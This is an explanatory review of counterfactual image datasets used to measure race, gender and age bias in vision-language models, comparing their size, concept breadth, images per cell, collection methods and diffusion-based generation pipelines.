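# Counterfactual Image Datasets for Measuring Demographic Bias: Dataset Size and the Number of Social Concepts

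## What these datasets contain and how their size and breadth are counted

A counterfactual image dataset is a collection of pictures for testing whether an AI model responds differently to people because of their perceived race, gender or age. The pictures come in groups, and within each group the person changes while the activity, setting and pose stay as constant as possible. Researchers run the model on every picture in a group and compare its answers. These datasets range from a few hundred pictures to well over a hundred thousand. They also differ in breadth, which is the number of stereotypes they can test. A recurring complaint is that the datasets are either large or broad, but not both.

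*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) shows the same construction worker as a White man, an Asian woman, a Middle Eastern man, a Latino woman, a Black man and an Indian woman. The complete group has twelve pictures, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Suppose someone searches for "a construction worker" in an image search that runs on the model being tested. The query mentions neither race nor gender, so a model with no preference would return the twelve kinds of worker about equally often. If three of the first twelve results show White men, their share is 3/12, while a fair share would be 1/12. The usual measure of this difference is *skew*, the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the fair share, which here is ln 3, or about 1.1. A skew of zero means parity, and a group that appears too rarely has a negative skew. *MaxSkew* is the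 largest skew among all the groups compared.

The same result would be hard to interpret with ordinary photographs. Real construction workers stand in different light, wear different clothes and have different machinery behind them, and the hard hats in those three pictures might have caused the result. A feature that varies with race or gender and could explain the difference in output is called a *confound*. Matching the pictures removes confounds to the extent that the match is good.

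These datasets are used to test vision-language models. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main types. Models such as the widely used CLIP score how well an image and a text match, so a tester can sort images under labels or rank them for a search. Captioning and chat models write text about an image, and the tester reads that text or compares the probabilities the models give to words such as "his" and "her".

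Chat models can be tested directly. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a model a portrait, an occupation and a short biography and ask it to recommend a salary. If the salary changes when only the face has changed, the face is the likely cause.

### Attributes, concepts and cells

A *social attribute* is a perceived demographic characteristic of the person in the picture, such as race, gender or age group. Hall and colleagues had no contact with the people in their photographs, so their gender labels record how an annotator read someone's face, hair and clothes, not how that person identifies. The same is mostly true of the other datasets discussed below, and a generated picture shows no real person whose identity could be recorded.

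A *social concept* is a role, trait or situation that a model may wrongly associate with an attribute, such as nurse, belligerent or good student. A *cell* is one combination of attributes with one concept, such as "Black female doctor" or "old Latino man, belligerent".

The twelve construction workers form a *counterfactual set*, a group of images meant to be alike in everything except one or more social attributes. A *balanced dataset* only needs equal or similar numbers of images per group, and the images show different people in different scenes. VisoGender, which Hall and colleagues assembled from photographs on the web, is balanced in this sense. Its single-person pictures include five doctors whom annotators perceived as women and five whom they perceived as men, in ten unrelated photographs. Balance stops a model from scoring well or badly merely because one group has more images,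 but other differences between the images, such as who is wearing a hard hat, can still affect the score.

Crossing attributes lets testers look for *intersectional bias*, which is bias against a combination of attributes that does not show up when each attribute is checked separately. When Howard and colleagues searched for "doctor" with CLIP, the twelve results included slightly more women than men, but no Black women. A check on gender alone would not have shown a bias against women. This is more an illustration than a finding, because if the model chose at random, any given one of the twelve race and gender groups would be absent about one time in three. But gender totals can hide this kind of pattern, and a tester can look for it only in a dataset that has pictures for the combination.

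### The comparison by Cheng and colleagues

The best-known criticism of the size and breadth of these datasets comes from Cheng, Guo and colleagues in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. They wanted to reduce bias in chat models by training them further on suitable images, but judged that the large datasets covered only one social concept, usually occupation, and that the few covering several were too small to train on. So they made their own dataset, CMSC, using a diffusion model, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise step by step.

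To support the point, they compared CMSC with existing datasets, including VisoGender, SocialCounterfactuals (the generated dataset with the construction worker), PATA, FairFace and MMBias. For PATA, Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023, *DeAR*) sorted web photographs by scene. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019, *FairFace*) selected face photographs, mostly from Flickr, for racial balance. For MMBias, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023, *Multi-Modal Bias*) gathered images from Flickr to cover groups that work on race and gender had neglected. The condensed comparison below leaves out one general-purpose dataset with no social focus.

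| Dataset | Makers | Images | Social concepts, as Cheng and colleagues count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisoGender | Hall and colleagues | 0.6K | Occupation |
| PATA | Seth and colleagues | 5K | Occupation |
| SocialCounterfactuals | Howard and colleagues | 171K | Occupation |
| FairFace | Kärkkäinen and Joo | 108K | No annotations |
| MMBias | Janghorbani and de Melo | 3K | 14 minorities |
| CMSC | Cheng and colleagues | 60K | 18 balanced concepts |

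The table lists CMSC as having both many images and many social concepts, while two other large datasets have one concept or none and a small one has fourteen. The image counts are correct apart from some rounding down (VisoGender has 690 images and MMBias has 3,500). The concept counts in the last column are much less reliable because they do not all measure the same thing.

The counting problem is clearest with SocialCounterfactuals. Howard and colleagues started with 260 occupations and had 158 left after filtering out bad images. The table lists all 158 as "occupation". Cheng, Yang and colleagues were more explicit in their 2024 preprint, *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, where they wrote "1 concept: occupation". Yet "chef working" is one of the 18 concepts in CMSC, while chef, pastry chef and cook in SocialCounterfactuals together make up a small part of one concept.

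There are two consistent ways to count the concepts in these datasets. Counting individual concepts, meaning the things a picture can show a person as, gives 18 for CMSC, 23 for VisoGender and 158 for SocialCounterfactuals. The other way is to count kinds of concept. Cheng and colleagues sort CMSC's 18 concepts into three kinds: personality (five concepts, including compassionate and belligerent), responsibility (six, including weapon user and family) and education (seven, including good student and bad student). SocialCounterfactuals has one kind. A comparison of 18 with one would mix the two units, counting concepts for CMSC and kinds for SocialCounterfactuals.

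Cheng and colleagues probably care more about how many kinds of social concept a dataset covers, and by that measure their point has merit. A model could learn that nurses are not always women and still link belligerence to one race, and adding another hundred occupations to a dataset would do little to reveal that link. Among the large datasets in the table, only theirs depicts personality or education.

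The counts of 158 and 18 are both slightly misleading, though. The list of surviving occupations includes both "ceo" and "chief executive officer", both "policeman" and "police officer", and a couple of entries that are not jobs, such as prisoner and pensioner. Howard and colleagues also inspected the images by eye and found that those for accountants, economists, brokers, attorneys, mathematicians and several other occupations showed very similar people in formal clothes. Images for the medical specialities mostly showed generic doctors in coats or scrubs. They argue that this should not matter much for measuring bias, because they compute skew for each occupation separately. That seems right, because each score is still valid for its own pictures, but if economist and broker look the same, including both adds little breadth.

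Some of CMSC's concepts also overlap. In the prompts that Cheng and colleagues published with the preprint, "career" and "earning money" both show a person in a suit at a desk with a laptop and documents, in an office for the first and a home office for the second. The prompt for an old person with a university education describes someone whose schooling stopped at middle school, in nearly the same words as the prompt for "middle school". This may just be a copying error in the appendix, but if they used that prompt, half of the university cells show the wrong level of education.

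PATA is small, with 4,934 images, but the table's "occupation" label is too narrow for it. Seth and colleagues organised it into 24 scenes, of which only about five are jobs: doctor, photographer, pilot, singer and soldier. The others include bench, forest, kitchen, gun, shopping and drinking. Each scene comes with positive and negative captions, and the test is whether a model matches a caption more readily to one group than to another. For people on a bench, the captions include "software professional" and "homeless person", and for people running, "sprinter" and "fugitive from law". Some captions name occupations, but the 78 distinct positive captions and 88 negative ones also cover crime, poverty, intelligence and friendliness.

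MMBias raises a different problem, because its fourteen entries describe who the person is, which makes them attributes. They are five religions, four nationalities, three categories of disability (one of which is having none) and two sexual orientations. They are not all minorities either, since they include Christians, Americans and heterosexuals, although Janghorbani and de Melo sometimes use the phrase "minority subgroups". The mix-up is understandable, because Janghorbani and de Melo borrow their vocabulary from psychological tests of implicit bias, where the groups of people are the "targets" and the qualities that a subject links to them are the "attributes". They head the column for religion, nationality and so on "Target Concept", while Cheng and colleagues use the terms the other way round.

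MMBias has social concepts in the ordinary sense, but they are in the text. Janghorbani and de Melo measure how closely a model associates pictures of groups such as Muslims or Buddhists with words such as "terrorist", "peaceful" and "compassionate". CMSC also includes "compassionate", but shows it as a picture of someone with kind eyes offering help. Both datasets test much the same stereotype, but only CMSC needs new images for it.

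FairFace is not a counterfactual dataset, because its 108,501 faces are of different people. The faces are labelled by race, gender and age, and the dataset has no concepts. In the preprint, the table's caption described the whole list as "mainstream counterfactual datasets". The published caption accurately describes them as "used for model debiasing", but the body of the published paper still cites VisoGender and FairFace as examples of counterfactual datasets with too few images or too few concepts. By the definition above, only SocialCounterfactuals and CMSC in the table qualify. CMSC qualifies mainly for race, because Cheng and colleagues generated a separate base image for each combination of gender and age, and then varied race within each one.

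### Two kinds of breadth

*Breadth of attributes* is how many kinds of people a dataset shows, and *breadth of concepts* is how many roles, traits or situations it connects them with. It helps to distinguish them because a dataset can have a lot of one and little of the other.

MMBias has the broadest attribute coverage, with four dimensions that hardly any other image dataset includes, though Janghorbani and de Melo deliberately left out race and gender. FairFace has three attributes and no concepts, while VisoGender has 23 occupations and gender as its only attribute. SocialCounterfactuals covers race, gender and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed), but it crosses them two at a time, in three separate parts, so it has no pictures that vary race, gender and age together. CMSC crosses all three, with seven races, two genders and two ages, for a total of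 28 combinations.

Datasets with the same number of combinations can vary different attributes. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a benchmark for models that guess where a photograph was taken, also has 28 versions of every scene, but they combine seven races with four conditions of gender and attire. They test whether the model's guess at the location changes, not how it judges occupation or personality. GeoBiaset has about the same breadth of attributes as CMSC, but none of its concepts has a counterpart in the table.

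### Images per cell

Size and breadth pull against each other because the number of images a dataset needs is a product:

images = attribute combinations × concepts × repetitions

"Repetitions" is the number of images in each cell. It equals the number of counterfactual sets per concept when every set covers all the attribute combinations. The simplest case is FOCUS, the dataset of Chen and colleagues. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations and edited the face in every photograph into ten combinations of race and gender. That gives 6 × 8 × 10 = 480 images, with eight in each cell.

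Repetitions matter because a tester can learn very little from one picture per cell. In the earlier search for construction workers, a model that picked its twelve results at random would give some group three or more places about two times in three, making MaxSkew 1.1 or higher without any bias. Any single picture may also be odd in some way. A tester can average out these accidents only with several pictures per cell.

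Papers on these datasets usually emphasize the total, but dividing it by the number of cells gives a different impression. The table below does this for the datasets that show concepts in their images, with the largest first. It lists the three parts of SocialCounterfactuals separately.

| Dataset or part | Attribute combinations | Concepts | Images | Average images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
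| SocialCounterfactuals, race and gender | 12 | 158 | 95,232 | 50 |
| CMSC | 28 | 18 | 60,153 | 119 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, physical characteristics and gender | 10 | 158 | 50,520 | 32 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, physical characteristics and race | 30 | 158 | 25,080 | 5 |
| PATA, race and gender | 10 | 24 | 4,934 | 21 |
| VisoGender | 6 | 23 | 690 | 5 |
| FOCUS | 10 | 6 | 480 | 8 |

Ranking the datasets by images per cell gives a different order in several places from ranking them by total images. CMSC has about a third as many images as the whole of SocialCounterfactuals, but more than twice as many per cell as the part of SocialCounterfactuals with the most images per cell. FOCUS is the smallest dataset here, yet it has more images per cell than VisoGender. The part of SocialCounterfactuals that crosses physical characteristics with race has 25,080 images, 36 times as many as VisoGender,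 but they are divided among 4,740 cells, so both have about five images per cell. PATA has a fifth as many images as that part but four times as many per cell.

These averages are exact for FOCUS and VisoGender, because the makers fixed the number of images per cell in advance. For SocialCounterfactuals, they are accurate only if all 158 occupations survived filtering in each of the three parts and kept similar numbers of images. That is unlikely, especially in the part where only 836 sets remained. An occupation that kept more sets than average there has more than five images per cell, and others may have none. PATA's images are spread fairly evenly across race and gender but not age, with 3,748 showing young people and 1,186 showing old people, so dividing the cells by age as well would leave some with few images.

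The figure also depends on how a cell is defined. VisoGender's six "attribute combinations" are a man alone, a woman alone, and the four possible gender pairings of a worker with a second person, such as a patient or client. A tester who cares only about the worker's gender can pool these to get 15 images per occupation and gender, which would put VisoGender ahead of FOCUS. Cheng and colleagues count 198 pairs of attribute and concept in CMSC by adding the attribute values (seven races, two genders and two ages make 11) and multiplying by 18 concepts. Multiplying the values together instead gives the 504 cells behind the figure of 119. Both counts are legitimate, but they suit different questions. A tester who asks only whether a model treats men and women differently can use about 1,670 CMSC images for each concept and gender. Intersectional bias requires the count of 119, because a test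 for bias against old Southeast Asian women, for example, has only that many images per concept.

Cheng and colleagues set aside 48,134 of CMSC's images for training models and 12,019 for testing them. A bias measurement on the test images alone therefore has about 24 images per cell, fewer than in the race and gender part of SocialCounterfactuals. Howard and colleagues instead held back a fifth of their occupations, with all of their images, for testing. This kept around 50 images per cell but left only roughly 32 occupations to test on. CMSC therefore has the most images per cell of any dataset in the table when the whole collection is used, but it comes second to SocialCounterfactuals when testing a model after training.

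For a fixed number of images, covering more concepts leaves fewer images per cell. If the 60,153 images in CMSC were spread over 158 concepts, each cell would hold about 14. Matching CMSC's 28 combinations and its depth for all 158 occupations in SocialCounterfactuals would take more than half a million images. Adding attributes increases the number of images needed even more than adding concepts does, because every new attribute multiplies the size of each set. When Howard and colleagues crossed three attributes (physical characteristics, gender and race) on a small scale, each set needed 60 images, so some 16,000 images made only 266 sets. Spread over 158 occupations, that would be fewer than two images per cell.

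MMBias and FairFace are missing from the table because the formula does not apply to them in the same way. When the concept is expressed in words, the same picture of a person can be tested against "terrorist", "peaceful" or any other word, so the number of images does not depend on the number of concepts. MMBias has 250 images for each of its fourteen groups, however many words are tested. The number of combinations still multiplies with each added attribute, and that alone makes balancing difficult with photographs of real people. Kärkkäinen and Joo concluded that a perfectly balanced dataset was not practical, quoting earlier work that called it "infeasible to balance across all possible co-occurrences" of attributes. They thought it could be done in a laboratory, where the photographer controls who is photographed, but not with existing pictures.

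## Collecting and balancing real photographs

Researchers who build a dataset from real photographs gather many candidates, discard the unsuitable ones, label the people in the rest and balance the groups. They lose images at every stage. The rarest combination of attributes usually limits the dataset's size, because a balanced dataset needs the same number of images for every combination.

### Finding the photographs

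Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of FairFace from YFCC-100M, a huge public collection of Flickr images, and added some faces from Twitter and online newspapers. They ran a face detector over the Flickr images without preselecting any, because they thought the easier methods used for earlier datasets could bias the sample. Photographs of politicians and celebrities are easy to find, but politicians may be older than most people and actors more attractive. A web search for "Asian boy" may return mostly stereotypical faces.

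White faces tend to dominate an unselected sample, though. To correct for this, Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled 7,125 randomly drawn faces, used them to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped using photographs from the United States and Europe. The dataset is fairly even across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

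This worked because country predicts race fairly well. It predicts age much less well, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) found FairFace imbalanced across race and age groups. Sampling also cannot supply enough people from groups that hardly appear in the source. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US Census categories, which include Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, but dropped both groups because they found so few examples.

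Researchers can't easily sample pictures of a particular group or activity at random, so they have to rely on keywords. For MMBias, Janghorbani and de Melo used 10 to 12 Flickr search terms for each of fourteen groups and retrieved the 1,000 most relevant images per group. Annotators removed pictures that were irrelevant, explicit or showed private information, and Janghorbani and de Melo randomly selected the final 250 per group from the rest. The total of "around 3,800" in their abstract includes about 350 text phrases as well as the 3,500 images. MMBias also has pictures of pleasant and unpleasant things, such as butterflies and prisons, for comparison.

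Janghorbani and de Melo report that the only earlier image dataset to cover religion, disability and sexual orientation had fewer than 20 images for each group in those categories. Even 250 images per group was therefore a large increase.

However, the choice of keywords affects which pictures a search returns. A photograph can show that someone is Buddhist or gay only through some visible sign, such as clothing, a temple or a flag, so a keyword search probably favours photographs where these signs are obvious. Janghorbani and de Melo examined CLIP's internal representations of the images and found that the religions formed clearly separate clusters, while Islam and Arab nationality overlapped. The separation suggests that the pictures match their labels, but it also means that a bias score for "Muslim" might partly reflect how a model responds to headscarves or mosques.

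### Adding a concept to the picture

FairFace has no social concepts because its images are cropped to the face, which removes uniforms, tools, rooms and nearly everything else that might show what a person does. Seth and colleagues argue that any link a model makes between such a face and a caption is "incidental at best", because nothing in the image supports the caption.

This seems a little too harsh. If a model matches "doctor" to White faces more readily than to Black ones, and the picture contains nothing else to go on, that is still evidence of bias. Seth and colleagues themselves tested models on FairFace with 16 positive and 16 negative captions. But face crops can't reveal a bias that depends on the situation. Their example is a person drinking water from a bottle. A model might mistake the water for alcohol, an otherwise harmless error that becomes offensive if the model makes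 it mainly for one racial group. Testing for this bias requires a picture that includes the bottle.

PATA contains photographs of people in 24 scenes, collected from image search engines and stock photo collections. The photographs were sorted by hand to keep the demographic groups roughly even. The captions were then written by considering how a person in each scene might take offence. For someone at a computer, the captions that test for racial bias include "software professional" and "cyber-criminal". For someone in a laboratory, they include "genius" and "bio-terrorist".

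PATA covers a lot for its size, but it has little data in places. Seth and colleagues report an average of just over one positive and one negative caption for each pairing of scene and attribute, and their appendix lists age as an attribute in only eight scenes. Some of their published counts also conflict. According to the main text, each scene has between 100 and 400 images, but a list in the appendix gives between 21 and 67. The figures in that list add up to 834, the same as the number of images labelled Indian, so it probably covers only that group. If so, the scene with guns has only 21 pictures of Indian people, men and women together. The race labels add up to 4,872, which leaves 62 of the 4,934 images unaccounted for.

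VisoGender pairs photographs showing an occupation with captions that test gender. Hall and colleagues wrote the captions from a template, such as "the doctor and her stethoscope" for a picture of one person and "the doctor and her patient" for a picture of two. A model has to choose between "her" and "his". When the doctor and the patient are the same gender, it can choose correctly without identifying which of them is the doctor, but when one is a man and the other a woman, it has to work that out from the scene. For image search, the tester uses a neutral query, "the doctor and their patient", and counts how many of the top results show men.

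Because of this design, VisoGender needs six gender arrangements for every occupation, two with one person and four with two people. Five photographs per arrangement makes 30 images per occupation.

A smaller line of work starts from text. *VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) builds on an existing text dataset of stereotypes. According to *debiaSAE* (2024), it contains about 1,000 images on gender, profession, race and religion, each with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical caption.

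### Missing combinations

Hall and colleagues took their list of occupations from Winogender, a text-only test of gender bias. They searched Google Images and Pexels, a stock photo site, with phrases that named an occupation, a gender and an object or a second person. A picture had to be a real photograph of one or two adults, with a working web address and no stock-photo watermark. It also needed an open licence that did not forbid machine learning. They usually kept the first five pictures that qualified.

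An occupation entered the dataset only with a full set of images, so a shortage in any one of the six arrangements excluded the whole occupation. The example that Hall and colleagues give is the plumber. They could not find five suitable photographs of a female plumber with a male client. (The plumber would have gone anyway, because they also dropped occupations for which the caption made no sense, and "the plumber and their houseowner" was one of these.)

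Such a search quickly becomes impractical, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one in fifty photographs of plumbers shows a female plumber, that half of all plumber photographs include a client, and that half the clients are men. A researcher would have to go through about 1,000 photographs to find five female plumbers with male clients, before checking any licences. Finding five male plumbers with male clients would take only about 20 photographs, and collecting more photographs of male plumbers would not help find the female ones.

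Hall and colleagues point out that these gaps are not random. An occupation drops out when pictures of one gender in that job are scarce. Few men or few women may do the job, or photographers and search engines may underrepresent the ones who do. In either case, a model trained on web images has probably been trained on the same imbalance, so the excluded jobs are likely to be among those with the strongest stereotypes. The average bias over the 23 remaining occupations may therefore be lower than over the original list.

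It is hard to say how much lower. Some lopsided jobs survived, including engineer, and Hall and colleagues found only an inconsistent relationship between a model's errors and the share of men in each US occupation. The surviving list leans towards white-collar work, with nine of the 23 occupations in their "office" sector, which covers law, finance, engineering and architecture. Without a count of the occupations they rejected from each sector, it isn't clear whether the full-set rule or the original list caused this.

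Dropping the rule would allow more occupations, but they would then differ in which arrangements they included. A model that does badly on pictures of two people would score worse on occupations with more of these pictures, for reasons unrelated to gender. Hall and colleagues suggest working with a stock photo company, which they lacked the resources to do, or adding synthetic images.

More attributes would make the rule far harder to meet. If VisoGender also had to include workers from each of FairFace's seven race categories, every occupation would have 42 arrangements and need 210 photographs. A shortage in any arrangement would exclude the occupation, so few would be likely to qualify.

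### Labelling people by appearance

For FairFace, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if these workers could not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every face for which the model's prediction differed from the label. The VisoGender researchers labelled their images themselves.

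Discarding faces whose race annotators disagree on makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes people whose race is hard to judge from a photograph. The resulting dataset probably contains too many people who look typical of their group, so a bias score measured on it may not apply to everyone else.

Perceived labels are a weakness for some purposes but not others. A model can use only the picture, so perceived race is the right thing to record when testing whether it treats people who look Black worse than people who look White. But perceived labels can hide a model's errors when the annotator makes the same mistakes. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, asked people for their own pronouns and found that CLIP often misgendered those whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he".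 An annotator going by appearance might have labelled some of them as women, and CLIP's errors would then have counted as correct answers.

### Licences and broken links

FairFace, MMBias and VisoGender all use only openly licensed images, which further reduces the number of photographs available. The copyright owner, often the photographer, normally grants the licence, and it does not show that the person in the picture consented. Xiang and colleagues write that many dataset developers wrongly assume a Creative Commons licence resolves privacy concerns. Hall and colleagues did not notify the people in their photographs, and assumed from the licences that those people knew the pictures were for public access. They provide a form for requesting removal or a corrected label, but only people who find out they are in the dataset can use it.

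Researchers can lose a dataset of photographs if its makers withdraw it. Xiang and colleagues compared their own dataset with 27 other datasets of people. The makers had withdrawn seven of these and mentioned consent for only four.

Individual images disappear too. VisoGender consists of web addresses and labels, so users have to download the photographs themselves. *Wake Vision* (2024) reports that about 12% of the images in Open Images, a much larger dataset that also consists of links, were no longer available in late 2023.

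Losing 12% of the images would hardly matter in a collection of nine million, but each occupation in VisoGender has only 30 links and needs all of them to work. If each link had an independent 12% chance of failing, an occupation would have a 0.88³⁰, or about 2%, chance of keeping all 30, and probably none of the 23 occupations would still have a full set. The real rate may be quite different, since VisoGender links to other sites and Hall and colleagues committed to checking the links every six months. Still, two teams that download it a year apart may not be testing on the same images.

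The losses may not be entirely random either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images that had disappeared from another web-scraped dataset with 1,000 that were still available. The missing images had slightly more detectable faces on average, which suggests that pictures of people may be slightly more likely to disappear.

### Paying people for their photographs

The most thorough attempt to avoid these problems is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025. Data vendors recruited people to submit photographs of themselves, including old ones, and paid them at least the local minimum wage. Every subject signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony hosts the images itself, so the dataset does not depend on external links that could break.

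The vendors delivered 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Xiang and colleagues rejected 6,868 of them for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. The team also randomly removed images from groups that had too many, according to Hutiri and Hoag (2025) in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. The remaining 10,318 images, 36% of those delivered, show 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

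The vendors' fees therefore come to about $30 per remaining image. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost roughly another $450,000, which raises the total to about $74 per image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 per image, a photographic dataset the size of SocialCounterfactuals would cost about $5 million in vendor fees alone, and it would still show different people in different places.

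Consent also did not produce a balanced dataset. The plan was an even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but Hutiri and Hoag report too few older people and too few with lighter skin. Almost 45% of the images come from Africa and just over 4% from Europe, roughly the reverse of the usual imbalance in web photographs. Fraud may have made the shortage of older people worse. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to send in pictures of someone else. The images that Xiang and colleagues removed as suspicious were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people.

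FHIBE covers an unusually wide range of attributes, but most combinations of them have few images. Crossing age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, which range from one image to 1,129, with a median of nine. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups on which models did best and worst, they left out any with fewer than ten people.

The annotations include outlines of body parts and clothing, 16 body poses, 47 kinds of interaction with people or objects, 16 types of scene, weather, and lighting. Hutiri and Hoag's list of labels has no occupations or personality traits. Scene is probably the label closest to a social concept, and Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP was more likely to predict a rural setting for people of African or Asian ancestry.

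FHIBE doesn't label people's occupations, so a tester can study occupation only by asking a model about it. Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, what the people in the photographs did for a living. Some answers were harmless, such as "teacher", but others were "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", in patterns that matched stereotypes about gender and ancestry. This is good evidence of bias, but without occupation labels a tester can't use FHIBE to check whether a model recognises female doctors as reliably as male ones.

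Users could add such labels, since the terms of use allow new annotations. But the terms forbid using FHIBE to evaluate certain high-risk applications in areas such as education, work, immigration and law. This may well rule out testing a hiring tool, even though stereotypes about occupations could do some of their worst damage in hiring.

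## Generating counterfactual sets with diffusion models

A researcher can generate a picture of a female plumber with a male client instead of searching for one, and doesn't need anyone's consent. But making the images in a counterfactual set match is difficult, because a single bad image can spoil the whole set. Howard and colleagues generated 5.4 million images for SocialCounterfactuals and kept 170,832.

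### From captions to matching pictures

Every caption in SocialCounterfactuals consists of a prefix, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Howard and colleagues used 260 occupations from four earlier lists and four prefixes that differ only in wording, such as "a photo of" and "a picture of". The three pairings of race, gender and physical characteristics give 12, 10 and 30 combinations, or 52 in all, so there are 4 × 260 × 52 = 54,080 captions. They also generated images for personality traits and religions, but discarded them.

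The captions fall into 3,120 groups, one for each combination of prefix, occupation and pair of attribute types. Each group should become a set of matching pictures, but changing one word of a prompt often changes the whole image a diffusion model produces, even when it starts from the same random noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, kept the noise fixed while changing "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, and the new pictures had almost nothing in common with the old one.

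Their solution, Prompt-to-Prompt, works on the part of the model that connects words to places in the picture, which is called cross-attention. At each denoising step, the model calculates how much each word should influence each place. The resulting weights form an attention map:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q has a row of numbers for each place in the picture, and K has one for each word. Their product is large where a place and a word match. Here d is the length of each row, and the softmax turns the results into the weights M, which add up to one for each place. The model then multiplies M by a third table, V, which holds what each word contributes, so M controls where in the picture each word takes effect.

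To make a matching pair, Prompt-to-Prompt generates images from both prompts in parallel, starting from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the second prompt's attention maps M with the first prompt's but keeps the second prompt's values V. If the prompts are "White male doctor" and "Asian female doctor", the new attributes take effect where the old ones did, and the coat and equipment stay in roughly the same places.

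The layout of a picture settles early, so copying for only the early steps preserves the composition and leaves the details free to change. Copying at every step can preserve too much of the original. In one example from Hertz and colleagues, it kept a bicycle that the edit should have replaced with a car.

How long to copy the attention maps depends on the edit. Changing skin tone requires little change in shape, while making someone "obese" alters their whole outline. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) faced this problem in *InstructPix2Pix* when they used Prompt-to-Prompt to make training examples for an image editor. They couldn't tell the best setting from the captions, so they generated 100 pairs for each edit, copying the maps for a random 10% to 90% of the steps in each pair, and used CLIP to select pairs whose images differed in the same way as their captions.

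Howard and colleagues adopted the random share and the 100 candidates, and extended the method from pairs to whole sets. They generated 100 candidate sets for each of the 3,120 groups, or 312,000 in total, using up to 256 specialised AI chips.

### Three filters

The first filter used CLIP to measure similarity, with a maximum score of 1. Every image in a set had to score at least 0.2 against its own caption, and every pair of images had to score more than 0.2. The caption requirement probably caused most of the rejections, because CLIP tends to give even a good match between an image and a caption a fairly low score, while two pictures of people usually score far above 0.2. The second filter removed sexual or other explicit images, and the third checked whether CLIP could recognise the attributes.

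| Part of SocialCounterfactuals | Images per set | Candidate sets | Left after similarity filter | Left after explicit-image filter | Left after attribute filter | Images generated per image kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 | 13 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 10 | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 | 21 |
| Physical characteristics and race | 30 | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 | 124 |
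| Total | | 312,000 | 21,359 | 21,116 | 13,824 | 32 |

The similarity filter removed 93% of the candidates. It removed the largest share from the part that crosses physical characteristics with race, which accounts for 58% of the images that Howard and colleagues generated but only 15% of those they kept.

The attribute filter removed 10% of the sets in the race and physical characteristic part, compared with 39% in the race and gender part, mostly because the standard was lower. For each image, CLIP chose the best label from a list, such as "a male person" or "a female person", and a set needed a minimum number of correct labels. Howard and colleagues chose the minimums that agreed as closely as possible with their own judgements of 100 sets from each part. A race and gender set needed the correct gender in all 12 images and the correct race in at least nine. A race and physical characteristic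 set needed the correct race in only 13 of 30 images and the correct characteristic in eight. Guessing at random among the five characteristics would give about six correct labels.

A low minimum may be reasonable if CLIP misses things that a person can see, such as a small tattoo. But it makes passing the filter weak evidence that the 30 images show what they should.

Howard and colleagues also checked quality by hand, though only for race and gender. Before the attribute filter, 90.8% of 1,200 sampled images were correct. In another 5.2%, the annotators could not tell the person's gender, typically because the person was facing away. Most of the remaining errors showed a man where the caption described a woman. This happened in 12 of the 100 images meant to show Middle Eastern women, but in only two of the 100 meant to show Asian women.

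The reported accuracy after the attribute filter is 97.5%, but this figure seems to apply to gender alone. It is the average of 99% for men and 96% for women in a table of how well CLIP detects gender. That table covers 1,138 images, about the number left from the 1,200 after excluding those of unclear gender, so the figure may be a little optimistic.

A bias test compares whole sets, so the share of sets without errors matters too. If errors were independent, 97.5% accuracy would leave 74% of the sets of 12 without errors (0.975¹²). The true share is probably higher, because the images in a set have the same layout and a person who faces away in one is likely to face away in the others.

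### The cost of larger sets

Howard and colleagues don't explain why the three parts lost such different shares of their sets, but a rough calculation from their counts accounts for much of the difference. Suppose each image passes the similarity filter with probability p, independently of the others. A set of n images is kept only if all of them pass, so the share of sets kept is pⁿ.

In the race and gender part, 12.6% of the sets of 12 survived, which implies that p is about 0.84. Only 0.9% of the sets of 30 survived, which implies that p is about 0.86. The images in the two parts could therefore have been about equally good, even though the survival rates differ by a factor of 14.

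The sets of ten fit less well. Only 7.0% of them survived, a smaller share than of the sets of 12, which implies that p is about 0.77. Perhaps physical characteristics are harder to draw, or CLIP gives lower scores to captions that mention them. But the sets of 30 also include physical characteristics, and if p were 0.77 for them, about 35 of the 104,000 candidates would have survived instead of 958.

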